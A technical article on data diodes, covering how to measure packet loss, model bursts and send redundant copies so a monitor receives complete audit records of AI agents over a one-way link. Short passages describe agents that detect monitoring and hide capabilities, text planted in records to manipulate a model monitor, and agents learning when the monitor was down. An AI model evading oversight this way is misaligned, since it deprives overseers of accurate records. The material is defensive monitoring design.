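# Forward error correction and gap detection on one-way telemetry links

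## What a one-way link takes away

A one-way link is a network connection that carries data in one direction only, with no return path even for acknowledgements. Operators use such links for telemetry, such as records that a power station, a voting system or a server running AI agents sends out about its own activity. A record is one logged event, such as an agent's tool call, and a packet is the unit that the network carries or drops. On an ordinary connection, the receiver reports which packets arrived and the sender resends the others. Because a one-way link doesn't allow this, the sender must add redundancy in advance (forward error correction), and the receiver must use the packets that arrive to work out which are missing (gap detection).

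Most one-way links use a data diode, a device whose hardware can pass data in only one direction. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70 from an optical splitter and two media converters, small boxes that turn copper Ethernet signals into light. They ran no fibre from the receiving converter's transmit port and covered the port with electrical tape, so an intruder who took over the receiving computer could not send anything back. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, and most are used in nuclear power plants or government networks that handle classified information.

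Sources differ on whether a firewall with one-way rules is a type of diode. Kerkhof (2021) counts it as one in *Design for a TCP/IP transparent FPGA-based network diode*, a master's thesis from Delft. Story and den Besten do not, because an attacker who breaks into a firewall can rewrite its rules. Their usage is better where a capable adversary may be on the other side of the link.

### What TCP does with the return path

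Most programs are written for a two-way connection, usually the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). According to Kerkhof, TCP carried over 85 per cent of the world's data in 2021. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the current standard, specifies sequence numbers to detect losses, checksums to detect damage, and retransmission to repair both.

Suppose a sender transmits three packets of 1,000 bytes each. TCP numbers every byte, so the packets hold bytes 0–999, 1000–1999 and 2000–2999. The first packet arrives, and the receiver returns an acknowledgement with the number 1000, meaning that it has every byte before 1000 and needs byte 1000 next. The network drops the second packet. The third arrives, and the receiver returns 1000 again, because acknowledgements are cumulative and cannot skip missing bytes. The sender keeps a copy of all unacknowledged data and runs a timer. When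 the timer expires, or sooner if several identical acknowledgements come in, the sender resends the second packet. Once that arrives, the receiver returns 3000, and the sender can discard its copies.

Before any data flows, the two ends also use the return path for the three-way handshake, an exchange of three messages in which each end confirms the other's starting sequence number. Every acknowledgement sent back also carries a window, the number of further bytes the receiver will accept, which keeps a fast sender from overwhelming a slow receiver.

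TCP cannot open a connection across a data diode because the reply to its opening message cannot get back to the sender. Even if the connection were forced open, the sender would fill the receiver's window, wait for an acknowledgement, and resend the same bytes until it timed out.

The trouble starts below TCP. Westmacott (2003), in *Unidirectional Networking*, tried to send the word "Hello" over a one-way fibre. The sending computer first had to find the receiver's hardware address, which computers on a local network do by broadcasting an Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) request. The receiver got three requests and answered each one, but the answers could not get back to the sender, so the message was never sent. Once Westmacott had typed in the address by hand, the message crossed in a single packet. Story and den Besten also entered the address manually, and they had to feed some of the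 sender's light back into its receive port because Ethernet's automatic negotiation fails when that port receives no light.

### A proxy on each side

Few operators want to rewrite every program that produces logs, so they commonly put a proxy computer on each side of the diode. As Kerkhof describes it, the source program opens an ordinary TCP connection to the proxy on its own side, which supplies the handshakes and confirmations the program needs. That proxy extracts the data from the TCP stream and sends it across the diode in a protocol that needs no replies, normally the User Datagram Protocol (UDP). UDP treats each packet as independent and has no acknowledgements; Westmacott reports its nickname, "send and pray". The proxy on the far side reassembles the data from the packets and opens a new TCP connection to the log store.

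With a proxy on each side of the diode, an acknowledgement tells the source program only that the nearer proxy has the record. It does not confirm that the record crossed the diode, so a program that deletes its own copy on receiving the acknowledgement may be deleting the only one. Kerkhof notes that the proxies themselves also lose data beyond recovery when their buffers are too small or their software fails. Any mechanism that replaces TCP's reliability has to run on these two machines.

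Devices called data pumps offer a compromise by letting a trickle of acknowledgements back through. In *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, Jones and Bowersox considered them for election systems, where the counting computer must publish results without exposing itself to the internet. They rejected data pumps partly because the devices were too complex for a lay observer to inspect and see that they were safe. They also objected to any return path, however narrow, because a single bit is enough to carry the message "nobody is watching so it is safe to cheat now".

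### Why an overseer of AI systems would want this

An overseer would also not want an AI agent to receive that message. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a design pattern called silent monitoring, in which a monitor collects records of an agent's actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. The monitor does not query the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write findings anywhere the agent can read them. Findings go separately to a human evaluator. Lu is concerned that a capable agent may detect the monitoring and then alter its behaviour or conceal its capabilities. Software could provide the one-way channel, but a data diode enforces the direction physically, so it does not depend on a program in which the agent might find a flaw.

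Story and den Besten apply two classic security models to diodes. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, which deals with secrecy, a system that cannot send anything out keeps its secrets even after an attacker has compromised it. A monitor at the receiving end of a diode cannot send anything back, so its detection rules and findings stay out of the agent's reach over that link. Under the Biba model, which deals with tampering, a system that receives nothing from less trusted systems is safe from them. The watched system receives nothing across the diode, so the operator can add a monitor without opening a new way into the production network.

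The monitor gets no such guarantee, since it has to receive data from an untrusted system. The one-way link still gives it a good deal of practical protection, because the agent cannot log in to the monitor or hold a session with it without receiving replies. But the records still get through. Westmacott points out that an attacker with detailed knowledge of a receive-only computer might exploit a flaw in it, though the attacker could not probe it first or find out whether the attack worked. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) raises the version of this risk that matters most for AI oversight. Where a language model reads the records, text planted in a record could be used to manipulate the model, and a diode does not prevent this.

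### Erasures and corrupted packets

A packet can be lost or can arrive with the wrong contents. *Forward Error Correction (FEC) Framework* (Watson, Begen and Roca, 2011) defines an erasure as lost data where the loss can be detected, so a missing packet is an erasure if the receiver can tell that it is missing.

Erasures are much easier to repair than errors in unknown places. If a sender transmits every record twice and one copy goes missing, the receiver can use the other. But if both copies arrive and disagree, the receiver can't tell which is correct without a third copy to form a majority. With the more efficient codes that engineers use in practice, a given amount of redundancy can generally repair about twice as many erasures as such errors.

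Checksums turn damaged packets into missing ones, which are easier to recover. The sender computes a short number from the packet's contents and attaches it. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the packet if the two numbers differ. *The Use of Forward Error Correction (FEC) in Reliable Multicast* (Luby, Vicisano and colleagues, 2002) relies on the network layers to discard damaged packets this way, so the code only has to handle erasures, or missing packets. Watson and colleagues build the same step into their model of the link, the packet erasure channel, on which a packet either arrives intact or does not arrive.

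Discarding packets that fail a checksum means that one flipped bit loses the whole packet. This is worthwhile for audit records, because a record known to be missing does less harm than one with an unnoticed error. Some damage still goes undetected. The UDP checksum is 16 bits long, so random damage has about one chance in 65,536 of passing it, and some systems switch it off. Ethernet's check is stronger, but it covers only transmission along the cable, not errors in a proxy's memory. A designer can attach a longer checksum to each record at the source, or a cryptographic authentication code if deliberate alteration is a concern, since anyone who changes a packet can recompute a plain checksum to match.

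### Twenty million records a day

Suppose a site runs a large number of AI agents and sends 20 million audit records a day through a data diode to a monitor. Each record is 1,200 bytes and travels in its own packet, which fits within Ethernet's usual limit of 1,500 bytes. That comes to about 231 packets a second, 24 GB a day and 2.2 Mbit/s on average, before packet headers add a few per cent.

On a gigabit link like the one Story and den Besten built, this is about 0.2 per cent of what the hardware can carry. Bandwidth is not the constraint, although an average doesn't show the load in the busiest second of the day. The number of records makes the problem hard. If the link lost 1 per cent of packets, 200,000 records would go missing every day. Even a loss rate of one in a million would mean 20 missing records a day, any of which could be the tool call that an investigator later needs.

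### What theory says is lost

A return path does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, meaning one that affects each packet independently of the rest. Shannon's *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* proved this in 1956, even for a return path that is free, instant and perfect. Capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit with an arbitrarily small chance of error, given long enough blocks of data. A link that erases a share p of packets, each independently, has a capacity of 1 − p with or without feedback. At 1 per cent loss, it can deliver 99 packets' worth of data for every 100 packets sent.

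MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding with feedback* describes how a sender with feedback can repeat each item until it gets through, which takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, where p is the loss rate. At 1 per cent loss, the example site would send its 20 million records and learn that 200,000 had failed. Repeating those would leave about 2,000 missing, the next pass about 20, and the one after that, on most days, none. The site would send about 20.2 million packets in total, or 0.99 records delivered per packet sent.

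Without feedback, the sender cannot find out which 200,000 records need repeating. It could repeat every record, but that doubles the traffic and still leaves some missing. Shannon's theorem guarantees that it can do far better. Erasure codes achieve this by producing repair packets that can replace whichever packets are missing, so the sender does not need to know which were lost. With long enough blocks, about 1 per cent of extra traffic is again nearly enough, so the diode barely reduces the achievable data rate.

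A one-way link that can lose any packet cannot guarantee that a message gets through. Shannon showed that if every pair of inputs to a channel can produce the same output, every code of finite length has some chance of error. A link that erases packets meets this condition, because any packet can be lost. Suppose the link loses each packet independently with probability p, and the sender uses n packets to convey one of M equally likely messages. All n packets are lost with probability pⁿ, and the receiver can then only guess, so the chance of error is at least (1 − 1/M) × pⁿ. For ten packets at 1 per cent loss, pⁿ is 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible, but no finite amount of redundancy brings it to zero. The greater danger is that losses may not be independent. Story and den Besten found that they often come in clusters, and a cut fibre loses every packet until someone repairs it.

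A sender with feedback escapes this limit by sending until the data is delivered. Shannon showed that when the number of packets is fixed, feedback cannot eliminate the chance of error on such a channel either, and according to the MIT notes, it hardly shortens the blocks required. But the gain is large when the sender can stop early or send more as needed. In the notes' example of a channel that flips 11 per cent of bits, reaching 90 per cent of capacity takes blocks of about 3,000 bits without feedback and about 200 bits on average with it. For telemetry, shorter blocks mean the monitor waits less time for a repaired record.

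TCP stops retransmitting after enough failed attempts and reports the failure to the program using it, which can then keep its copy of the data, try another route or raise an alarm. On a one-way link, the sender gets no report. It has to decide when to delete its copies without confirmation that anything arrived, and it would keep transmitting even if the receiver had been switched off for a week. Jones and Bowersox accepted this limitation in their election system, which counts as working only when administrators can see data arriving on the far side of the diode.

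## Measuring packet loss and removing its causes

Before adding redundancy, a designer needs to know how many packets the link loses and where. On a test bench, the designer can find out by comparing the packets that entered the link with those that came out. Story and den Besten did this with their $70 diode and traced almost all of the loss to the receiving computer, not the fibre.

### Tracing the lost packets

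They connected two small Linux computers through the diode and also by an ordinary cable, so that the sending computer could start and stop the receiving program. Each trial sent 1 Gbit (125 MB) of random data. A trial succeeded only if the data at both ends had the same hash, a short fingerprint that changes when any bit changes. They ran 10,000 trials of each configuration.

Most of the tests used a custom program called minimal, whose core is 44 lines of Python. It has no redundancy, so the whole transfer fails if one packet is lost. The sender and receiver can also hash every packet, and comparing the two lists of hashes shows exactly which packets were lost.

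The Linux kernel puts arriving packets in a receive buffer until the program reads them. If the buffer is full, the kernel discards the packet and adds one to a counter called RcvbufErrors. Story and den Besten ran 400,000 trials on Linux, of which 18,484 failed. In all but eight trials, the counter matched the number of missing packets. Overflowing buffers caused 99.99 per cent of the packet loss, because the receiving program emptied them too slowly.

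That percentage depends on which configurations they tested. Three poor ones produced 18,224 of the 18,484 failures. A well-tuned receiver would lose far fewer packets to overflow, so other causes would make up a larger share of the remaining losses.

Those other causes caused the loss of about one packet in 50 million. Story and den Besten could not identify them but suspect the kernel or the hardware. The trials sent roughly 8 billion packets, so the rate corresponds to about 170 lost packets in eight trials, one of which lost 109. At this rate, the example site would lose an average of 0.4 of its 20 million records a day. In practice it would probably lose nothing for weeks and then twenty or more records at once, though eight incidents are too few for a firm estimate.

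### Why receivers fall behind

The Linux results show how much the receiver's set-up matters. Each row of the table changes one thing and holds the rest constant.

| What changed | Held constant | Transfers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Receive buffer: 213 kB, then 8.4 MB | 1,472 bytes of data per packet, no rate limit | 9.85%, then 99.99% |
| Data per packet: 1,472, then 9,216, then 65,507 bytes | 213 kB buffer, no rate limit | 9.85%, then 99.36%, then 99.95% |
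| Writing: in the thread that reads packets, then in a separate thread | 65,507 bytes per packet, 213 kB buffer, 500 Mbit/s | 32.62%, then 100% |
| Sending rate: 500 Mbit/s, then 750 Mbit/s, then 1 Gbit/s, then no limit | One thread for reading and writing, 65,507 bytes per packet, 213 kB buffer | 32.62%, then 75.29%, then 99.11%, then 99.61% |

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program runs independently of its other threads. A program with only one thread can't read from the buffer while it is writing output, and packets keep arriving in the meantime. Holding all the data in memory and writing it out at the end worked about as well as adding a second thread, but this doesn't suit a telemetry link, which runs indefinitely.

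Larger packets helped on Linux because the program does a fixed amount of work for each packet, but they don't help everywhere. On macOS with an 8.4 MB buffer, only three of 90,000 transfers failed, and all three used the largest packets at 1 Gbit/s. Each lost a single run of 13 to 80 packets.

Story and den Besten also tested netcat, a networking tool that comes with Ubuntu, the version of Linux they used. Only 93.89 per cent of its transfers succeeded. netcat is written in C, which is usually much faster than Python, but minimal did better even with a single thread and no rate limit. They attribute this to netcat's smaller packets. It sends 16,384 bytes at a time, so it has to handle about four times as many packets as minimal.

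In the last row of the table, sending more slowly made transfers more reliable with a separate writing thread, as one would expect, but much less reliable with a single thread. Something similar happened on macOS with a 213 kB buffer and 9,216-byte packets, where success fell from 99.98 per cent at 1 Gbit/s to 97.99 per cent at 500 Mbit/s. Story and den Besten do not explain the effect, but operators can't assume that slowing the sender is safe.

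Other work also suggests that overload is the main cause of packet loss. In *Enhancing Syslog Message Security and Reliability over Unidirectional Fiber Optics*, Anton, Csereoka and colleagues (2024) sent log messages through a low-cost diode and needed to repeat them only when the link was congested. Commercial vendors publish no reliability figures, so outsiders can't tell whether expensive diodes are more reliable.

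### How an average hides the peaks

A buffer has to hold data that arrives faster than the program can read it. The space needed is the arrival rate minus the reading rate, multiplied by the length of the burst. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) tested this formula on a network switch with a 2.57 MB buffer. The formula predicted that traffic at 294 Gbit/s would overflow the buffer after 139 microseconds, and the first losses came after 138.

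Bursts that short don't show up in ordinary monitoring. In another experiment in the same paper, a receiving program that could handle about 65 Gbit/s lost packets when traffic jumped to 100 Gbit/s for 500 microseconds in every 10 milliseconds. The rate averaged over each second was only 24 Gbit/s, well below the program's limit.

The example site's average of 231 packets a second is just as misleading, because the buffer can overflow even at that rate. A 213 kB buffer holds at most 177 of the site's 1,200-byte records, and fewer in practice because the kernel also counts its own bookkeeping data toward the limit. If the receiving program stops reading for 0.8 seconds, perhaps because a disk is busy, the buffer overflows. This can happen even though the average is far below the nearly 14,000 packets a second that minimal received on Linux without a failed transfer, even with the small buffer.

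Suppose the sending proxy restarts and releases a backlog of 20,000 records at the full speed of the gigabit link, about 100,000 packets a second. A receiver that reads 14,000 packets a second reads only 2,800 during the 0.2-second burst, so the buffer would have to hold the other 17,200 records, or about 21 MB. An 8.4 MB buffer has room for 7,000, so the site loses about 10,000 records, though the day's average hardly changes. If the proxy sent no more than 10,000 packets a second, the backlog would take two seconds to clear and the receiver could keep up.

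A larger buffer would also have saved those records. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, develops a diode program called lidi that sends data in blocks, groups of packets that an erasure code protects together. ANSSI's *Tweaking parameters* sizes the receive buffer to hold 127 blocks of 512 packets, at 1,500 bytes a packet:

1,500 × 512 × 127 = 97,536,000 bytes

Less than 100 MB of memory holds about 81,000 of the site's records, or nearly six minutes of average traffic. At this site's rates, there is little reason to allocate less.

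### Tuning the link step by step

Story and den Besten advise developers to reduce packet loss before adding error correction. Error correction takes computing time, and a receiver that is busy decoding may drop more packets. Making changes in the following order lets an engineer see the effect of each one.

1. Run a baseline test with a simple program, using the site's real record size and its busiest rate. Number or hash every packet, compare the two ends, and repeat the test after each change. The common testing tool iperf3 won't work across a diode, because it opens a TCP connection before it sends any UDP packets.

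2. Read the kernel's drop counters before and after each run. Red Hat's *Tuning UDP connections* gives the Linux command, `nstat -az UdpSndbufErrors UdpRcvbufErrors`, which covers the sending and receiving buffers. If the receive counter rises by the number of missing packets, the next three steps should help. If packets vanish while it stays still, the fault may be in the network card, the fibre or the sender. The counter can also miss drops: Dumazet (2026) approved a Linux patch to count packets dropped from a newer intermediate queue, which the system-wide counters had left out. Red Hat says that administrators can ignore a very small rate of drops, but that advice doesn't suit audit records.

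3. Enlarge the receive buffer. On Linux, an administrator first raises the maximum, `net.core.rmem_max`, from its default of 212,992 bytes. This only raises the ceiling. The program must still request the larger size, and it needs a restart to do so. ANSSI also sets the network card's own queue to its maximum. One of its other settings needs care: it enters 97,536,000 for `udp_mem`, which Linux man-pages' *udp(7)* defines in memory pages, not bytes. With the usual 4,096-byte page, that allows about 400 GB, which is effectively no limit.

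4. Give reading its own thread, and leave parsing, decoding and disk writes to others. The documentation for rsyslog, a widely used log server, likewise suggests more worker threads when UDP packets go missing. At high rates, CrabeDeFrance's *Performance and fiability parameters*, a manual for lidi, recommends reserving processor cores for the receiving threads so that other work can't interrupt them.

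5. Try larger packets. Ethernet equipment often supports frames of about 9,000 bytes, though every device on the path must use the same setting. Seven of the site's records would fit in one, and a 65,507-byte packet would hold 54. However, losing that packet would then lose all 54 records. At 231 records a second the receiver doesn't need the relief, so the site does better with one record per packet.

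6. Limit the sending rate and keep it steady. CrabeDeFrance advises measuring what the link can carry before choosing the limit. Story and den Besten suggest filling quiet periods with padding, since some of their receivers did worse at lower rates. The engineer should also check the rate actually achieved. With 1,472-byte packets and a limit of 500 Mbit/s, minimal managed only about 140 Mbit/s because it paused after every packet. On macOS a limit is essential, since the system discards outgoing packets when it isn't ready to send them.

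7. Make the manual entry for the receiver's hardware address permanent. If a restart erases it, or someone replaces the receiver's network card, every record goes missing. Some programs avoid the problem by sending to a broadcast address, which every machine on the local network accepts.

Whatever loss remains after these steps is left to redundancy.

### Modelling losses that come in bursts

To plan that redundancy, a designer needs to know how the remaining losses cluster. Engineers often use the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which the link is always in one of two states, good or bad. In the simplest version, every packet gets through in the good state and none does in the bad state. Before each packet, a link in the good state turns bad with probability q, and a link in the bad state recovers with probability r. The overall loss rate p and the average burst length B are then:

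p = q / (q + r)

B = 1 / r

Haßlinger and Hohlfeld write in *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services* that Gilbert's 1960 model let some packets through in the bad state, and that Elliott's 1963 version also allowed some losses in the good state. Gilbert's model suits diodes better than the simplest version because the packets that Story and den Besten lost together were sometimes close to each other in sequence, with others arriving in between.

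An engineer can estimate the simplest version of the model from a test log. In that version, q is the share of received packets that are followed by a lost one, and r is the share of lost packets that are followed by a received one. The log needs to be long. Gilbert showed that his own method, which estimates one more parameter, can give probabilities below zero or above one when the log is short. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld simulated sending Deutsche Telekom traffic over a link with too little capacity for it, then compared the resulting loss patterns with two-state models. The models reproduced the variation in loss fairly closely over stretches of up to 100,000 packets.

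If the example site loses one packet in a million, in bursts that average 20 packets, then r is 0.05 and q is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The site would lose about 20 records a day, typically in one run, during which the monitor can't see what the agents did. Independent losses would scatter the same 20 records through the day. With bursts, a copy sent immediately after a lost packet would usually be lost too, because the probability of losing the next packet is 1 − r, or 95 per cent. If losses were independent, that probability would be one in a million.

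Test software can simulate the wrong losses without any obvious sign. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes a mobile-network testbed with an emulator, a program that imitates a lossy link. Early versions passed the emulator only the first parameter, so the supposed bursts were independent losses. A later version passed both parameters but set q to the intended loss rate of 1 per cent. With r at 35 per cent, the model's loss rate was 2.78 per cent. For a chosen loss rate p, q must equal p × r / (1 − p), which here is 0.35 per cent. A designer who tests redundancy on an emulator should first measure the losses it produces.

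### How much a clean test proves

Story and den Besten call a configuration reliable if all 10,000 of its transfers succeeded. The fastest reliable configuration on Linux that needed no administrator privileges for its buffer used 65,507-byte packets, a separate writing thread and a limit of 500 Mbit/s. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure runs from 0 to about 3/n. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n.

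For 10,000 trials, the upper limit is 0.03 per cent. The example site sends 24 GB a day, the equivalent of 192 of these transfers. At the upper limit, that would mean 0.058 failures a day, or one every 17 days. Story and den Besten tested this configuration in two experiments and saw no failure in either, so pooling the results halves the limit to one failure every 35 days.

Pooling assumes that the failure rate stays the same from one experiment to the next, and other results cast doubt on that. At 750 Mbit/s, the same set-up passed all 10,000 trials in one experiment and failed once in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. With no rate limit, it failed 5 times in one and 19 times in the other, and chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a hundred pairs of experiments. Something changed between the experiments, so even the 17-day figure may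 be optimistic.

Applying the figure to the site is only illustrative. Each test transfer sent about 1,900 large packets in roughly two seconds. The site would send the same amount of data in about 104,000 small packets over seven and a half minutes. The receiver would have more time at this slower pace, but it would have to handle 54 times as many packets and also parse and store the records. The tests don't show which effect is larger. They also counted failed transfers rather than missing records, and one failure could mean a single missing packet or dozens.

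*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection was and how long the observation lasted. Story and den Besten's detection was very thorough because they used hashing, but their transfers lasted only a few seconds and couldn't reveal faults that take days to appear. When they sent much longer streams between the Mac computers, the operating system crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. If such a crash took the site's receiver down for five minutes, the monitor would miss about 69,000 records, far more than it would lose in a year at one packet in 50 million.

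The site therefore has to run its own long test at its own load. By the rule of three, the link would have to run for about 90 days without an incident of loss to show with 95 per cent confidence that incidents occur less than once a month.

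## Sending each record more than once

The simplest form of redundancy is to send every record twice. Suppose the example site loses one packet in 1,000, independently of the others, a far higher loss rate than on a well-tuned link. With one copy, it loses 20,000 of its 20 million records every day. With two copies, the chance of losing both is one in a million, so the site loses 20 records a day. A third copy reduces the loss to one record every 50 days.

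Sending each record twice adds 100 per cent overhead. Erasure codes protect records with much less extra traffic, but repetition is easier to build, and the receiver can recover a record from either copy without waiting for the rest of a block. Begen and Perkins (2014), in *Duplicating RTP Streams*, a standard for sending live audio and video twice, add that repetition takes little processing and has predictable overhead. At the example site, doubling the traffic would bring it to 4.4 Mbit/s, which is less than half a per cent of a gigabit link's capacity.

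Begen and Perkins forbid duplication where congestion is the main cause of loss, because the extra packets make congestion worse. Duplication also makes loss worse on a diode whose receive buffer overflows. Twice the traffic fills the default buffer in half the time, so the site's receiver could stop reading for less than 0.4 seconds, instead of nearly 0.8, before the buffer overflowed.

### Why adjacent copies fail together

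The figure of 20 missing records a day depends on the losses being independent. In the simplest Gilbert–Elliott model, the chance that a link which has just lost one packet also loses the packet k places later is:

p + (1 − p)(1 − q − r)ᵏ

As before, p is the loss rate, q is the link's chance of turning bad, and r is its chance of recovering. The second term is the effect of the burst, which decreases with distance. The table uses the same loss rate of one in 1,000, but with bursts that average 20 packets.

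| Packets between first and second copy | Chance of losing the second copy too | Records missing a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19,000 |
| 10 | 60% | 12,000 |
| 50 | 7.8% | 1,550 |
| 100 | 0.69% | 140 |
| 200 | 0.10% | 21 |

Copies sent back to back save only 1,000 of the 20,000 records. Copies sent 200 packets apart, the length of ten average bursts, save almost as many as they would if losses were independent. The wider spacing adds no traffic, but it uses some memory at the sender, and a record whose first copy is lost arrives later.

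Real networks also lose neighbouring packets together. For *Best-Path vs. Multi-Path Overlay Routing* (2003), Andersen, Snoeren and Balakrishnan sent probes between 30 internet hosts for 14 days. When the network lost the first packet of a back-to-back pair, it lost the second 72 per cent of the time, so a second copy cut the loss rate only from 0.42 to 0.30 per cent. *Low latency via redundancy* (2013) cites a more favourable measurement by Chan and colleagues, in which the network lost 0.48 per cent of single packets and both packets of 0.07 per cent of pairs. At those rates, a second copy cuts losses sevenfold, compared with about 200-fold if losses were independent.

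*Low latency via redundancy* suggests that a gap of a few milliseconds might help further. Andersen and colleagues found that it helped only a little. A gap of 10 milliseconds lowered the 72 per cent to 66, and 20 milliseconds lowered it to 65. They cite Bolot's 1992 measurements of a single internet path, where the effect disappeared at about 500 milliseconds. The percentages won't apply to a diode, which has no routers, but an overflowing receive buffer drops runs of packets much as an overflowing router does. A gap of half a second is a precaution that needs little memory, since the example site would have to hold about 115 records, or 139 kB.

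### How pydiode spaces its copies

Story and den Besten wrote a second program, pydiode, which sends everything twice by default. It works as follows:

1. The sender cuts the data into packets and groups 100 of them into a chunk, which it labels red.
2. It gives each packet a seven-byte header containing the chunk's colour, the number of packets in the chunk, the packet's own number within it and the length of the data. It pads short packets so that all are the same size.
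3. It sends the whole chunk in order, then sends the whole chunk again. Each copy therefore follows its original by 100 packets.
4. It labels the next chunk blue, the one after that red, and so on. Packet numbers restart at zero in every chunk, so the receiver uses the colour to tell a new packet from a repeat.
5. The receiver puts the packets in order and outputs the chunk once it has all of them.
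6. When the data ends, the sender transmits a black chunk. Each packet in it carries a SHA-256 digest, a type of hash, of everything sent. The receiver compares this with the digest of what it received.

Story and den Besten ran 10,000 transfers of 1 Gbit for each setting on Linux.

| Rate limit | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Mbit/s | 100% succeeded, 2.54 s | 100% succeeded, 5.02 s |
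| 750 Mbit/s | 99.89%, 1.74 s | 100%, 3.40 s |
| 1 Gbit/s | 99.74%, 1.35 s | 100%, 2.64 s |
| None | 99.62%, 1.21 s | 100%, 2.35 s |

With one copy of each record, 75 of the 40,000 transfers failed, and with two copies none did, although the transfers took almost twice as long. Two copies at full speed still finished slightly sooner than one copy at 500 Mbit/s, the only single-copy setting without a failure.

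These tests used the 213 kB buffer, and a larger one would have helped nearly as much as sending a second copy. When minimal sent single copies of the same size at the same four speeds into an 8.4 MB buffer, only one of 40,000 transfers failed. On macOS, where pydiode gets the larger buffer without special privileges, every single-copy transfer succeeded, so the second copy only added time.

Repetition was also easier to handle in the tests than it would be with live telemetry. At a given rate limit, pydiode took longer to send the second copies, so the receiver had no more packets to handle each second. A site that produces records continuously has to double its packet rate instead. For the example site, that means 463 packets a second, which is still a light load.

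Story and den Besten chose chunks of 100 packets after seeing clusters of up to 80 lost packets. Losing up to 100 consecutive packets removes at most one copy of each. But one of their Linux trials lost 109 packets close together. If those were consecutive, pydiode would lose both copies of up to nine packets, depending on where the run began. At 46 per cent of the possible starting points, the run would span two chunks and remove only one copy of each packet. If surviving packets separated some of the lost ones, the losses would cover a longer stretch, and the number of packets with both copies lost would differ.

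Chunks of 1,000 packets would survive such a run and need only 1.2 MB of memory at the site's record size. Setting the spacing in seconds would be better still. At full gigabit speed, 100 of the site's packets pass in about a millisecond, so a receiver whose buffer stays full for ten milliseconds could lose both copies of every record in several chunks of that size.

The rest of the design suits files better than streams. A telemetry stream has no end, so the closing digest would never come unless the sender cut the stream into files, perhaps one an hour. If both copies of one packet are lost, the receiver holds back the other 99 in the chunk. Holding them back makes sense for a file, which is useless with part of it missing, but a receiver of audit records should release them. Two colours are also too few for long losses. If the link loses an entire blue chunk, the receiver gets two different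 red chunks in a row and can't tell them apart by colour.

### Copies that outlast an outage

A half-second delay between copies doesn't help when the receiver is down for five minutes, because the site loses both copies of almost all the 69,000 records (83 MB) sent in that time. In *Duplication Delay Attribute in the Session Description Protocol*, Begen, Cai and Ou (2014) say that the delay should be at least as long as the longest outage the data must survive. They were writing about networks that recover within tens or hundreds of milliseconds, but the rule works equally well for outages that last minutes.

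With a delay of ten minutes, the sender has to hold about 139,000 records, or 167 MB. It still sends the first copy of each record immediately, so the monitor receives almost everything live and gets the missing records ten minutes late. The delayed copy also covers ordinary bursts, so the overhead stays at 100 per cent. If ten minutes is too long to wait for a record lost in a burst, the sender can transmit a third copy after half a second. Begen and Perkins say that three or more copies are rarely used because the overhead is high and the benefit small, but three copies of the site's traffic would use only 0.7 per cent of its link.

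The delay should cover more than the receiver's restart. Cogent DataHub, a commercial program for industrial data, has to refresh its connection across a hardware diode periodically in case the receiver has failed and recovered. Everything sent between the failure and the next refresh is lost, even if the receiver restarts sooner.

A second outage can also hit the delayed copies. Suppose a malformed record crashes the receiver. Ten minutes later its second copy arrives and crashes the receiver again, just as the sender is repeating the 69,000 records missed during the first crash, so both copies of those records are lost. The receiver can reduce this risk by writing packets to disk before interpreting them, and by setting aside any record it was processing when it crashed.

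For longer outages, a person can request a repeat. Cogent DataHub stores past data on the sending side, and an operator can set it to transmit from an earlier point. This covers the missed period and sends some data twice. The store must go back far enough, which takes 72 GB at the example site if nobody notices a failure for three days. The person making the request also manually carries information back across the diode. An AI agent that can see the repeat, or the operator's instruction, could learn when the monitor was not receiving.

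### Repeating schedules

Jones and Bowersox avoided having to choose a delay by proposing to send election results as a continuous repeating stream, as stock prices traditionally were. Each record gives one candidate's votes in one precinct and ends with a checksum. A silence a few characters long follows, so that a receiver can find the start of the next record after an error. A receiver that misses a record gets it on a later pass. At the 9,600 baud their device could reach, a county with 10,000 such records would send the full set about every eleven minutes.

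This works because the set of results is small and stops growing after the count. An audit log keeps growing, so the sender has to drop old records from the cycle to make room for new ones. *FCAST* (Roca and Adamson, 2013), a specification for sending files to many receivers, calls this kind of repeating schedule a carousel. The sender repeatedly transmits a fixed set of files and can send important ones more often. Whenever it adds or removes files, it starts a new numbered version of the carousel and can send a list of that version's contents. A receiver returning after a long break can tell from the version number that it has missed earlier versions.

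FCAST is a simpler relative of FLUTE, a protocol for one-way file delivery. Paila, Walsh and colleagues (2012) specify in *FLUTE* that the sender describes every file in a delivery table, which gives at least the file's identifier and location and can add its size and hash. They recommend protecting the table better than the files, for example by repeating it regularly, because a receiver generally can't recover a file without its table entry. The sender can also mark the table complete to tell receivers that no more files are coming.

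The example site could group its records into hourly files and repeat the last 24 hours' files once an hour. This would send each record 25 times, an overhead of 2,400 per cent, but the total would be about 5,800 packets a second. That is 5.6 per cent of the link's capacity and less than half the rate that minimal received without a failed transfer. After a night without a receiver, the monitor would have the missing records within about an hour of restarting. Sending a single copy a day later would cover the same outage at 100 per cent overhead, but the repair could take up to a day.

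### Two links at once

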